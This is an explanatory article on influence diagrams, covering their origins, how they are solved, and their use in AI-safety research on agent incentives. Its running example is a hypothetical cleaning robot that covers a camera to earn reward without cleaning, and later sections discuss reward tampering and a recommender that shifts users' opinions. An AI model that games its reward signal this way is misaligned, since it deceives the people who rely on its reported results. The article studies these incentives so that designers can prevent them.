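# Influence diagrams with explicit utility nodes and their use in analysing the incentives of AI agents

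## What an influence diagram contains and how one is solved

An influence diagram is a graph that represents a decision problem. It has separate kinds of node for uncertain events, for choices, and for the quantity the decision-maker wants to maximise. Arrows show which quantities depend on which others, and what the decision-maker knows when choosing. Once an analyst has added numbers for how likely the events are and how good the outcomes are, a mechanical procedure finds the best choice in every situation the decision-maker might face.

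Decision analysts, who help people and organisations make hard choices under uncertainty, devised influence diagrams at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California in the 1970s. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have also used them to study the incentives of AI systems. They draw the AI system as the decision-maker and work out its incentives from the graph, meaning what it would gain by learning a fact, controlling part of its surroundings, or tampering with the signal that scores its behaviour. This analysis uses the nodes, arrows and arithmetic of decision analysis almost unchanged.

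### Origins

Decision trees are an older way to represent decision problems than influence diagrams. A tree branches at every choice and every uncertain event, so each path from the root to a leaf represents one complete scenario. Trees are easy to understand but grow fast. Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, points out that a problem with n two-valued variables has 2ⁿ scenarios, which makes a tree impractical for a problem with 50 variables.

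Analysts at SRI ran into this limit in 1973 while modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to see whether the agency should put more resources into intelligence and what its information was worth. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, a later note in *Decision Analysis*, there were too many scenarios for a conventional tree. The analysts first used the new diagrams to get smaller trees that needed fewer probability estimates, then found that the diagrams also helped them talk to experts and policy makers. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, credit the graphical convention to Miller and the name to Howard, both members of the SRI circle.

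The analysts called shrinking a tree "coalescence". Miller (1974), in *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, a progress report to the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, describes it as removing redundant portions of a tree. His extreme case is a Markov process, in which the future depends on the past only through the present state. Without coalescence, the tree for such a process is infinitely large. He cites an internal memorandum of October 1974 titled "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams". The fuller SRI report, *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis* by Miller, Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Rice, followed in 1976.

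Howard and Matheson then wrote the paper that most later authors cite. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recalls that it circulated as a 1981 technical report that readers had to track down for themselves; it appeared in a collection of papers on decision analysis in 1984, and in a journal only in 2005. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, begin by complaining that mathematical descriptions communicate poorly with most people, who have no training in them. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) described the benefit of their invention as replacing awkward manipulations of several trees with a single diagram.

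### Nodes and arrows

A *chance node* represents an uncertain variable that the decision-maker does not set directly. Its parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Each chance node has a table that gives one probability distribution over the variable's values for each combination of its parents' values, or a single distribution if it has no parents. When the parents' values fully determine the variable, the table contains only zeros and ones. Papers on AI often call a chance node a "structure node".

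A *decision node* stands for a choice. It has a list of options but no probabilities, because solving the diagram determines how to choose. A *utility node* holds a real number that measures how good the outcome is, computed from the values of the node's parents. Decision analysts usually call it a value node. Chance nodes are usually drawn as ovals, decision nodes as rectangles and utility nodes as diamonds.

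Arrows come in two kinds, depending on the node they point to. An arrow into a chance node or a utility node marks an input to that node's table or formula. An arrow into a decision node, called an *information link*, marks something the decision-maker will know when choosing. The best choice depends on every table in the diagram, not just on what the decision-maker will have seen. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, therefore warns against reading the arrows into a decision as showing what it "depends upon".

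An analyst assumes more by leaving out an arrow than by drawing one. An arrow from X to Y allows the probabilities of Y to vary with X but doesn't require it, whereas a missing arrow rules out any direct dependence, whatever numbers are assigned later. Shachter describes this as making strong assertions about irrelevance and weak ones about relevance.

The arrows in an influence diagram may not form a cycle. When two variables affect each other, as prices and quantities do in a market, the analyst removes the cycle by giving each variable a separate node for each point in time.

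A cleaning robot makes a small example. The robot is alone in a room with a camera on the wall that reports whether the floor is clean. It can clean the floor, put a cover over the camera, or wait. The diagram has six nodes:

- *Floor before* (chance): dirty with probability 0.6, clean with probability 0.4.
- *Decision*: clean, cover or wait.
- *Camera condition* (chance): covered if the robot chose to cover the camera, uncovered otherwise.
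- *Floor after* (chance): a clean floor stays clean. A dirty floor becomes clean with probability 0.8 if the robot cleans, and stays dirty if it does anything else.
- *Camera reading* (chance): "clean" if the camera has its cover on or if the floor after is clean, and "dirty" otherwise.
- *Utility*: a payment of 1 or 0, less the cost of the robot's action. Cleaning costs 0.2, covering costs 0.1 and waiting is free.

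The floor's state has two nodes, one for before the robot acts and one for after. Arrows run to *floor after* from *floor before* and the decision, and to *camera reading* from *camera condition* and *floor after*. The decision also has arrows to *camera condition* and to utility, the latter because acting reduces utility. No arrow enters the decision node, so the robot chooses without observing any of the other variables. There is no arrow from *floor before* to *camera reading*. This represents the assumption that, given the camera's condition and the floor's final state, the floor's earlier state makes no difference to the reading.

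The diagram still needs an arrow to show what the robot is rewarded for. Under design A, the robot receives a utility of 1 when the camera reading is clean, so the arrow runs from "camera reading" to "utility". Under design B, it receives a utility of 1 when the floor is actually clean afterwards, so the arrow runs from "floor after" to "utility". The two designs are otherwise the same.

### Policies and expected utility

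A *policy* is a rule that gives a choice, or a probability for each choice, for every possible observation. The blind robot has nothing to observe, so its policies are "clean", "cover", "wait" and random mixtures of these. A robot that could look at the floor before acting would have nine deterministic policies, since it could choose any of the three actions for a dirty floor and any of the three for a clean one.

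A policy fills the one gap in the diagram. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, separate the graph, which gives only the structure, from the model, which adds possible values for every node and probabilities for every node except the decisions. Add a policy π to the model and every node has a distribution. The probability of a complete outcome x, a value for every node at once, is then the product of the matching entries in all the tables, with the policy serving as the table for the decision. The *expected utility* of the policy is the average of the utility over all outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

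$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{x} P(x \mid \pi)\, U(x)$$

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

If the robot cleans, the floor ends up clean with probability 0.88, because either it was already clean (0.4) or it was dirty and the cleaning worked (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). If the robot covers the camera or waits, the floor ends up clean only if it started clean, which has probability 0.4. The reading matches the floor's actual state unless the camera is covered, in which case the reading is always "clean".

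| Action | Chance of a clean floor | Chance of a "clean" reading | Cost | Expected utility, design A | Expected utility, design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Cover | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.1 | **0.90** | 0.30 |
| Wait | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The best policy is to cover the camera under design A and to clean the floor under design B. A robot that chooses between actions at random gets a weighted average of the figures in its column, so it cannot do better than the best single action.

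### Why utility has a node of its own

Bielza and colleagues divide the numbers in an influence diagram into probabilities, which represent the decision-maker's beliefs, and utilities, which represent preferences. The robot's beliefs about floors, brushes and cameras are in the chance nodes and its preferences are in a separate utility node, so an analyst can change either without changing the other.

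The first change is to the robot's beliefs. If the floor under design B is dirty with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6, cleaning scores 0.76 and waiting scores 0.80, so the robot waits. It switches to cleaning when the probability rises above 0.25. If the probability stays at 0.6 but the brushes are worn, cleaning is still the best action as long as it works more than one time in three. In both cases the aim is fixed and the behaviour depends on the facts, which is how most people would want a cleaning robot to work.

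Under design A, no change to the beliefs about dirt and brushes will make the robot clean. Cleaning carries a penalty of 0.2, so it can never score above 0.80, even with perfect brushes, while covering the camera always scores 0.90. If the floor is almost certain to be clean at the start, the robot will wait instead. To get the robot to clean, the designer has to change either the numbers in the utility node (a covering penalty above 0.32 would make cleaning the best action) or the arrow that enters the node.

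A diagram may have several utility nodes, in which case the decision-maker maximises the expected value of their sum. Bielza and colleagues use the classic case of an oil wildcatter, a prospector who decides whether to pay for a seismic test and then whether to drill. One utility node holds the cost of the test and another holds the result of drilling. Splitting the robot's utility node into a payment node and a cost node would likewise change no figure in the table. Sums also suit problems that run over time. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice, each period has a state, an action and a reward, and each reward gets its own utility node. But if the value of one thing depends on the amount of another, the analyst cannot put them in separate utility nodes and must make both parents of a single one.

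Most authors also require that utility nodes have no children. This rule can be awkward when a score has consequences. For example, a robot that reads its first day's payment off a display and adjusts its conduct on the second day seems to need an arrow out of the utility node. Everitt and colleagues dropped the rule in 2019 for a similar reason, calling it an unnecessary restriction that made some situations awkward to model. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes the rule again in its definition. The difference matters little, because a utility node with children can be turned into a chance node and given a new utility node as a child, with the same value. The payment on the display is then modelled as an ordinary event, and the new node represents the robot's preference for a high payment.

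The last standard assumption decision analysts make is that, when a diagram has more than one decision, the decisions come in a fixed order and the decision-maker remembers every earlier choice and everything known when it was made. Analysts usually leave the implied information links out of the drawing to reduce clutter, so readers have to infer them. The robot makes only one decision, so the assumption doesn't affect its diagram.

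### Solving a diagram by removing nodes

The table above came from computing the expected utility of every policy. That works for three actions and no observations, but soon becomes unmanageable for larger problems. For some years, analysts solved influence diagrams by first converting them into decision trees. Scott Olmsted proposed a way to solve the diagram directly in his 1983 Stanford dissertation, and Shachter's 1986 paper *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* gave an algorithm that does this for any well-formed diagram.

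An influence diagram can be solved by removing nodes one at a time, adjusting the remaining tables at each removal so that the maximum expected utility stays the same. When only a utility node is left, its value is that maximum. Shachter gives the following procedure for a diagram that has no directed cycles, whose decisions are made in a fixed order, and in which each decision is made with knowledge of all earlier decisions and the information available when they were made.

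1. If a utility node has children, convert it in the way just described.
2. Then take the first of these operations that applies, and repeat until only a utility node is left (together with any facts that were known from the start):
   - Delete a *barren* node, which is a decision node or an unobserved chance node without children. Nothing that matters depends on it.
   - Remove the latest decision, if its only child is a utility node and the decision-maker observes all the other parents of that utility node. For each combination of observations, pick the option with the highest utility, write it down as the policy, and put that highest value into the utility node.
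   - Remove a chance node that the decision-maker does not observe before the latest decision and that has at most one utility node as a child. If it also has chance nodes as children, reverse those arrows first. Then replace the utility by its average over the values of the removed node.
   - Merge two utility nodes by adding them. It pays to put this off as long as possible, since small tables are cheaper to work with than large ones.

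Under design A the robot's diagram starts with no barren node, and the decision has three children, so the procedure turns to the chance nodes. It first removes *camera reading*, whose only child is the utility node. The utility then depends on the camera's condition, the final state of the floor and the action. The procedure removes *camera condition* next. The action determines the camera's condition, so the utility now depends only on the final floor and the action. Covering gives 0.9 whatever the state of the floor, cleaning gives 0.8 if the floor ends clean and −0.2 if it ends dirty, and waiting gives 1 or 0 respectively. Removing *floor after* means averaging over whether the cleaning works. If the floor started clean, cleaning is worth 0.8, covering 0.9 and waiting 1. If it started dirty, they are worth 0.6, 0.9 and 0. Removing *floor before* averages these values with weights 0.4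 for clean and 0.6 for dirty, which gives 0.68, 0.90 and 0.40. The decision now has only the utility node as a child, so the procedure picks the action with the highest value, records "cover", and ends with 0.90.

Solving design B goes differently from the start. Camera reading has no children, because the payment no longer depends on it, so it is barren and can be removed. That leaves camera condition without children, so it can be removed too. Both removals come before any arithmetic and are valid whatever the probabilities and utilities are. The floor before, the floor after, the decision and the utility remain, and averaging over the floor nodes gives 0.68, 0.30 and 0.40. Conclusions like this, which follow from the graph without the numbers, later made the diagrams attractive for studying AI systems that nobody can describe in exact figures.

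Neither calculation needed to reverse an arrow. Reversal comes in when a chance node has another chance node as a child at the time of its removal. Suppose that A points to B. The tables then give the probability of A and the probability of B for each value of A. Reversing the arrow means working out the same joint distribution the other way round, by Bayes' theorem:

$$P(b)=\sum_a P(a)\,P(b\mid a), \qquad P(a\mid b)=\frac{P(a)\,P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

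If the two nodes have other parents, every term is conditional on these as well, and after the reversal each node inherits the parents of the other. The reversal is allowed only if no other directed path leads from A to B, because otherwise the new arrow would create a cycle. In the robot example, we could remove the node floor before at the start by first reversing its arrow to floor after. Floor after would then have a table that depends only on the action (clean with probability 0.88 after cleaning, and 0.40 after the other two actions). Floor before would have no children, so we could remove it as a barren node. The order of removal affects the amount of computation but not the answer.

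Reversal is unavoidable in diagnosis problems, where the decision-maker sees an effect and has to reason back to its cause. Shenoy works through an example in which a disease, present in 10% of patients, tends to cause a pathological state, which in turn tends to cause a symptom. The state occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 15% of those without it. The symptom occurs in 70% of patients with the state and 20% of those without it. A physician sees whether the patient has the symptom and decides whether to treat. The utility depends on the treatment, the disease and the state, and ranges from 0, when a patient with both the disease and the state goes untreated, to 10.

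The arrows run from disease to state to symptom, which is the direction in which medical knowledge comes. The physician's information runs in the opposite direction. The procedure closes the gap in six steps:

1. Reverse the arrow from disease to state. The state has an overall probability of 0.215. Given the state, the probability of the disease is 0.372, and without it 0.025.
2. Remove the disease by averaging. Treatment is now worth 7.49 if the state is present and 4.10 if not; no treatment is worth 1.26 and 9.77.
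3. Reverse the arrow from state to symptom. The symptom has an overall probability of 0.3075. Given the symptom, the probability of the state is 0.489, and without it 0.093.
4. Remove the state by averaging. For a patient with the symptom, treatment is worth 5.76 and no treatment 5.60. For a patient without it, the figures are 4.42 and 8.98.
5. Remove the decision by taking the larger number in each case. The policy is to treat exactly those patients who show the symptom.
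6. Remove the symptom by averaging over its two values, which gives 0.3075 × 5.76 + 0.6925 × 8.98, or about 7.99.

The physician's decision must be eliminated after the disease and the state but before the symptom. The information link sets this order because it lets the policy depend on the symptom, while the physician can only average over the disease and the state. For a patient with the symptom, the two options are close (5.76 against 5.60), and a small change in the tables would reverse the recommendation.

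Shenoy counted 49 arithmetic operations for the influence diagram and 59 for an efficient decision tree. The diagram saves ten because it has no arrow between disease and symptom, so the calculation can deal with disease and state first, then with state and symptom, without building a table of all three. The saving is trivial in a problem of this size, but savings of this kind let diagrams handle problems whose trees would be too large to draw. Shenoy also finds the method wasteful, because it keeps a proper conditional probability for every node after each step and so divides by numbers that it later multiplies back in. Newer algorithms avoid these extra steps, and Bielza and colleagues list several that do not use arrow reversal.

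Decision trees keep an advantage when the sequence of events differs between scenarios. Bielza and colleagues give the example of an electricity company that may test the components of an advanced reactor before deciding what to build. There is a test result only if the company runs the test, and the regulator will not license the advanced reactor if the result is bad. The tree omits the branches that cannot occur and has 21 scenarios. An influence diagram has the same variables in every scenario, so the analyst must add an artificial test result called "no result" and attach a huge penalty to the forbidden option. That diagram expands into a tree with 144 scenarios. It still gives the correct solution, but it represents the problem less faithfully.

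### From advising a decision-maker to predicting an optimiser

In decision analysis, the client is the person who makes the choice. The probabilities are the client's own beliefs, the utility node represents the client's preferences, and the solution is a recommendation that the client is free to ignore. Other people's choices are chance nodes, because the client does not control them and is uncertain about them. In Shachter's example of a medical screening test, the treatment that follows the test is a decision node if the patient is the client, but a chance node if the client is the health-care provider and the patient will choose the treatment.

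Influence diagrams had been used to help decision-makers decide better. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed using them to understand and predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems trained to optimise an objective. The person who draws the diagram is now an outsider, typically a designer. The designer represents the AI system's choice as a decision node rather than a chance node, even though the system makes that choice. The designer then derives the probabilities of the system's actions, rather than guessing them, by assuming that the system will follow an optimal policy for the utility node in the diagram.

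The solution of the robot's diagram for design A can be read as advice or as a prediction. As advice, it is correct but useless to the owner of the floor, because the utility node represents the robot's payment and not the owner's wish for a clean room. As a prediction, it is a warning, worked out on paper, that a robot good at earning this payment will cover the camera. The prediction assumes that training produces a robot that follows the solution, and it is false if the robot does something else. Advice doesn't need this assumption, because it remains sound even if the client doesn't follow it.

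To predict what a system can bring about by its actions, the designer also needs the arrows into chance and utility nodes to represent cause and effect. For many other purposes, it would be enough for them to show which variables carry information about which. The graphs can often stay small. Everitt and colleagues restrict their analysis to diagrams with a single decision node, like the robot's. Such diagrams cover systems that learn to label examples and systems that pick one option at a time for an immediate reward. They also cover an agent that acts over many steps in a Markov decision process, if the designer treats the choice of the agent's whole policy as the one decision.

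## Drawing the diagram of an AI system

The cleaning robot's diagram was already given, but a designer who starts from a real system has to choose the variables, decide which of them the system sets, pick the quantity it maximises and place the arrows. Each of these choices can affect the behaviour that the solved diagram predicts.

### The procedure in five steps

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the example of an AI system that receives a weather report and answers questions about the weather. A designer could build its diagram like this:

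1. List the variables. The report contains measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The question and the answer are variables too, and so is that day's sunshine, which no instrument recorded.
2. Mark the decisions. The system chooses only its answer, so the answer is a decision node and the question is a chance node.
3. Choose the utility node. Here it holds the score that the developers give in training, which is 1 for an answer they evaluate as correct and 0 otherwise.
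4. Draw the causes. Sunshine affects the three measurements. The question, the measurements and the answer affect the score. Sunshine has no arrow to the score, because the developers cannot observe it and so cannot reward an answer for matching it.
5. Draw the information links. These run to the answer from the question and the measurements. There is none from sunshine, so the system can only infer it from the measurements.

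Sunshine is a *latent variable* for both the system and the developers, meaning that neither can observe it directly. A variable may be latent for one party and observable for another. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its existence from the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. In a diagram of Galle's decision, the telescope adds an information link.

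The first step is harder than it looks because everyday names for variables are vague. Decision analysts check variables with the *clarity test*. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), a 1994 conference paper that went online in 2013, describes the test as a thought experiment in which a variable passes if a clairvoyant who sees the past, present and future could state its value. "Cardiovascular status" fails, but "average diameter of the major coronary arteries, measured by angiography one year from now" passes. The robot's "clean floor" would need a similarly precise definition.

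### What the utility node stands for

An AI system's diagram has at least three candidates for the utility node: the user's interest, the output of the implemented reward function (the program or mechanism that computes the agent's reward), and the training objective. The choice between them can change the diagram's solution. Suppose the cleaning robot trains in a room where the camera is out of reach, so trying to cover it incurs a penalty of 0.1 and achieves nothing. The robot then works in the room described earlier, where it can reach the camera.

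| Utility node | What earns the payment of 1 | Best action | Whose behaviour this is |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's interest | A clean floor | Clean (0.68) | A robot that shares its owner's aim |
| Output of the implemented reward function | A "clean" reading, camera within reach | Cover (0.90) | A working robot that is good at earning its reward |
| Training objective | A "clean" reading, camera out of reach | Clean (0.68) | A robot that has learned to do well in training |

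The utility node should represent the user's interest when the diagram is used to advise the owner or set a standard. When the diagram is used to predict a robot whose reward depends on the camera, the node should represent that reward, because a process that searches for high-scoring policies compares them by the score it computes. On that score, covering is 0.22 higher than cleaning.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward from the implemented reward in its notation. The reward in state S is written R(S; Θ), where the parameter Θ determines how much reward each state earns. The intended reward function uses a value of Θ fixed by the task. The implemented reward function, which computes the reward the agent receives, uses another value, which may change over time.

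The robot may not learn to pursue the training objective itself. In the training room, a robot that aims at clean floors and one that aims at clean readings behave identically, and both score 0.68. They behave differently only when the camera is within reach. Solving the training diagram therefore predicts behaviour in training, but predicting behaviour in the working room requires a further assumption about what the robot learned to pursue. Similarly, Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy for question-answering systems is certain to produce an honest system if it relies only on feedback about behaviour, even if all the feedback is correct. The problem is smaller for an agent that keeps learning while it works, as in the model by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, because its training reward comes from the environment in which it works.

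Designers can also redesign a system by changing its utility node. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, considers a recommender that picks posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. If the utility node instead holds the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, the changed opinions no longer affect it. The paper adds that the model must predict what the original user would click. If its training data already include the effects of earlier posts on opinions, those effects still reach the utility node through the predictions.

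### Which variables feed the utility node

A designer can find the parents of a utility node by reading the program if the node represents an implemented reward function, but not if it represents a person's interests. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) proposes a rule for working out the parents from the causal graph.

The rule starts from what one fact adds to the value of another. If u(x, y) is the value of x and y together, the value of x given y is

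$$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y)$$

Vassend's condition is that once a variable's direct effects are fixed, the value the variable itself adds can depend only on its causes. For example, a doctor is deciding whether to give an antibiotic that may relieve a patient's symptoms but may also cause an adverse reaction, for which the patient may have a risk factor. If the doctor already knows whether relief and the reaction will each occur, the risk factor makes no further difference to the value of giving the drug. It still affects the *expected* utility of giving the drug, because it changes the probability of a reaction.

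If the condition holds, total utility splits into a sum with one term for each variable:

$$u(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \sum_i u\big(X_i \mid \text{direct effects of } X_i\big)$$

The designer then draws one utility node for each variable that has value of its own, with arrows from that variable and its direct effects, and leaves out terms that are always zero. In the antibiotic example, this gives four nodes, for symptom relief, adverse reaction, length of hospital stay and the patient's welfare. It also saves work, because for ten two-valued variables with at most two direct effects each, the separate terms need at most 80 entries, while a full utility table has 1,024.

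Splitting utility into separate nodes is safe only if the graph includes every shared effect of its variables, a requirement Vassend calls *value sufficiency*. For example, the value of drinking orange juice seems independent of the medicine one takes, so the two could have separate utility nodes. If they turn out to interact and cause a nasty side effect, the designer must add a node for the side effect and revise the terms for the juice and the medicine, but can leave the other terms unchanged.

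The rule is about how a person should value things, given what they believe about causes. Vassend derives it from three assumptions, one of which is that the value of an intervention depends on its effects. A reward program can break the rule without malfunctioning, because a programmer can reward any combination of inputs. The rule is therefore useful for writing down what the user wants, but not for predicting the behaviour of an agent whose reward function already exists.

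### Interventions and structural models

Whether a causal arrow is correct depends on what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x, replacing whatever normally determines X and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. A *soft intervention* changes how X depends on its parents without fixing X's value.

Setting a variable is different from observing it. Suppose the robot waits, so the camera stays uncovered. If the owner sees a "clean" reading, they can be sure the floor is clean, but if they force the display to show "clean", the probability that the floor is clean stays at 0.40.

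Everitt and colleagues make this precise with a *structural causal influence model*. It has four parts:

- A causal influence diagram, which is an influence diagram whose arrows into chance and utility nodes stand for cause and effect.
- A noise variable for every node, standing for everything the diagram leaves out.
- A function for every node except the decisions, which computes the node's value from its parents and its noise.
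- A probability distribution over the noise variables, which are independent of one another.

The policy is the function that determines the decision, and it uses the decision's own noise if the agent randomises. Adding the policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, in which every intervention has a definite effect.

Only two noise variables affect the outcome in the robot example. One determines whether the floor starts dirty, and the other whether the brushes work. Everything else follows by fixed rules. On a day when the floor starts dirty and the brushes would work (probability 0.48), cleaning earns 0.8, covering earns 0.9 and waiting earns nothing. A table of probabilities gives only averages over many days, whereas the structural model also gives what would have happened on the same day if the robot had chosen differently. Some of the incentive concepts in later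 sections depend on such comparisons.

In design A, the robot's payment depends on the camera. Suppose the owner fixes the camera so that nothing can cover it, which is the intervention do(camera condition = uncovered). If the robot keeps its old policy of covering, its expected utility falls from 0.90 to 0.30. If it works out a new policy for the changed room, it cleans and its expected utility is 0.68. An analyst has to say which case they mean. Friedl and colleagues build in the second by defining an agent as a map from interventions to policies. They call an agent *robustly capable* if the policy is optimal for every intervention.

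Interventions can also represent a change between training and use. For example, an intervention might raise the average temperature from 10°C to 20°C to represent weather reports from a hotter country. In another example, a jammed wind gauge always reports "no wind". If the developers check answers against a different weather station, a robustly capable system stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements. But if they check answers against the report itself, "no wind" remains the best answer.

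### Why probabilities are not enough

An influence diagram can have correct probabilities and still misrepresent causes. Heckerman and Shachter illustrate this with a bet on a fair coin. If the diagram leaves out the coin, it can give the correct probabilities without an arrow from the bet to the win, because the chance of winning is one half for either bet. But the bet does affect the outcome, since switching it on any particular toss would turn a win into a loss.

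Heckerman and Shachter introduced the term "causal influence diagram" for diagrams that avoid this fault. In these diagrams, once the values of a node's parents are fixed, changing the decisions cannot change the node's value. Causation is therefore defined relative to the decisions in the diagram. Where the decisions have no effect, an arrow may point from effect to cause, as long as the diagram still gives the correct probabilities. Heckerman and Shachter saw no practical loss in this, since a decision-maker who cannot affect a variable gains nothing by identifying its causes. In a 1995 follow-up, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, they argue that naming the decisions makes causal claims more precise.

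Everitt and colleagues require every arrow into a chance or utility node to be causal, whether or not the decision affects that node. In an appendix, they give two pairs of diagrams. The two diagrams in each pair have the same probabilities under every policy, and both satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's condition, but only one shows the right incentives. The faulty diagram in the first pair lacks an arrow from a variable X to utility, and the one in the second pair has an arrow between two variables pointing the wrong way.

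Design A gives an example of a missing arrow. The robot's action determines the camera's condition, so a designer could replace the arrow from *camera condition* to *camera reading* with one from the decision to *camera reading*. The reading would then be "clean" if the robot chose to cover the camera or if the floor is clean. The two diagrams would give the same probabilities under every policy. But suppose someone takes the cover off just after the robot has put it on. The chance of a "clean" reading would drop from 1 to 0.40 in the room and in the original diagram, but stay at 1 in the altered diagram.

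The altered diagram also misrepresents the robot's incentives. The *value of control* of a variable is how much the best attainable expected utility rises if the agent can also set how that variable behaves. If the robot could have the camera covered without losing any utility, it would wait and get 1 instead of 0.90, so the value of control of the camera's condition is 0.10. In the altered diagram it is zero, because the camera's condition affects nothing. A designer who relied on that diagram would conclude that the robot has no use for a covered camera.

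To see what reversing an arrow changes, consider design B, where payment depends on the floor, and suppose the robot sees the floor before it acts. Suppose also that the floor is dirty exactly when a resident has come in with muddy boots. The robot cleans a dirty floor, because cleaning it is worth 0.60 and waiting is worth 0, and it waits if the floor is clean. If the arrow runs from boots to floor, wiping the boots makes the floor clean, so the robot waits. If the arrow is reversed, wiping the boots changes neither the floor nor the robot's choice. Both diagrams have the same probabilities, and Heckerman and Shachter's condition allows both because the robot affects neither the boots nor the floor before it acts. But only the first diagram shows that the robot's decision responds to the boots and that clean boots would raise its expected utility from 0.76 to 1.

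The disagreement is about which interventions matter. For someone choosing among the listed decisions, interventions on those decisions may be enough. Someone analysing incentives also asks what would happen if other variables changed, and needs to know the causes of those variables too. Everitt and colleagues point out that the weaker condition becomes the stronger one if every node gets an extra decision node as a parent. To meet the stronger condition, the designer must know the causal structure, but for an AI system much of that structure follows from how its designers built the agent and its objective.

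### Decisions over several steps

Most reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn reward, act more than once. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues draw a Markov decision process with three steps, which is long enough to show how one period affects the next and short enough to read. It has states S₁, S₂ and S₃, actions A₁ and A₂, and rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃. The arrows are:

- S₁ and A₁ to S₂, and S₂ and A₂ to S₃, because each state depends on the last state and the last action.
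- Each state to the reward with the same number.
- S₁ to A₁ and S₂ to A₂, as information links.

This agent knows the rules of its environment. To draw one that doesn't, the designer adds two chance nodes. One represents the unknown rule for how states change and has arrows to the later states. The other represents the unknown reward function and has arrows to the rewards. Neither has an information link to an action. The second action now also gets information links from earlier states, actions and rewards, because these are evidence about the unknown rules. If utility nodes may not have children, the designer converts each observed reward into a chance node, as described earlier.

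In a *partially observed* Markov decision process, the agent sees an observation O instead of the full state S. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add a node at each step for the mechanism that produces the observation, with arrows from the state and the mechanism to the observation. In their model, the reward function also takes only the observations as input. Each action has information links from all earlier observations and actions. The robot under design A has the same core structure, with *floor after* as the state, *camera condition* as the mechanism and *camera reading* as the observation that determines the reward.

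Drawing links to a decision from all earlier observations assumes that the agent has perfect memory. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) drops this assumption and makes memory part of the diagram. In one of its examples, an agent can carry only one bit from one period to the next. In another, the agent chooses how accurately to remember, with a penalty for greater accuracy. For a system with limited memory, the designer should draw what it stores and leave out links from what it has forgotten.

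Benthall and Lujan also show how to build a large diagram out of smaller ones. They leave some variables at the start of a component without a probability distribution, so that another component can supply their values through shared variables, called a *bridge*. If the bridge adds no information about the later utilities once the later decisions and their observations are known, the later component can be solved first, for each value of the bridge. With 1,000 possible policies in each component and ten bridge values, this takes about 11,000 evaluations instead of a million.

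The bridge must include every channel between the components. In one example, a consumer divides money between two periods, and savings are the only link between them. If consumption in the first period also creates a habit that makes the same consumption less satisfying later, the bridge needs a second variable for the habit.

### Software

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library of the same name that implements these diagrams. The user lists the arrows and names the decision and utility nodes, and the library treats all other nodes as chance nodes. From the graph alone, it can list the variables on which a single-decision diagram admits an incentive, meaning that at least one assignment of numbers to the graph produces the incentive. Once the user adds numbers, the library can find an optimal policy and compute the effects of interventions.

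Their first example is a model that predicts applicants' grades. An application is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the model scores 1 for a correct prediction. PyCID returns the obvious policy, which is to predict a high grade for a strong application and a low grade for a weak one, with an expected utility of 1. In a larger version, the user can remove the model's access to an applicant's high school with one command and recheck the incentives. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, use PyCID for diagrams with several agents. They say it covers statistical association and intervention, the first two levels of a hierarchy whose third level is counterfactuals. PyCID cannot check whether the user's arrows match the real system.

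### Common errors

Three errors are easy to make, and each shows in a different way.

- A missing arrow. If the robot's designer forgets the arrow from the decision to *camera condition*, covering appears to be worth 0.30 and cleaning looks best at 0.68. The error shows when someone makes the robot cover the camera in a test and the reading changes although the floor is still dirty. A missing information link shows when the agent's choices vary with something it supposedly cannot see.
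- Two mechanisms in one node. A designer might combine *floor after* and *camera condition* into a single node called "room". The arithmetic still gives 0.90 for covering, but cleaning and covering now both work by changing the room, so the graph cannot separate the wanted influence from the unwanted one. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make the same point about the standard Markov decision process. It has no separate node for the implemented reward function, so an analyst cannot tell from it whether the agent is tampering with that function.
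- The aim in place of the reward. If the designer draws design B for a robot that runs on design A, the diagram predicts cleaning, but the real robot covers the camera. Its recorded payments, less costs, average 0.90, which is more than any policy could earn in the designer's diagram, while the floor ends up clean 40% of the time instead of the expected 88%.

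## Finding what the agent gains by knowing, and what its decisions respond to

Once a diagram matches the system, a designer can use it to work out which facts the agent would benefit from knowing and which changes in its surroundings would alter its decision. The designer can calculate both if the tables contain numbers, and can rule out some incentives from the arrows alone.

### Value of information

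The *value of information* of a variable X is how much the best attainable expected utility rises if the agent observes X before it decides. To calculate it, the designer solves the diagram twice, once with an information link from X to the decision D and once without:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(X) = V^*_{X \to D} - V^*_{X \not\to D}$$

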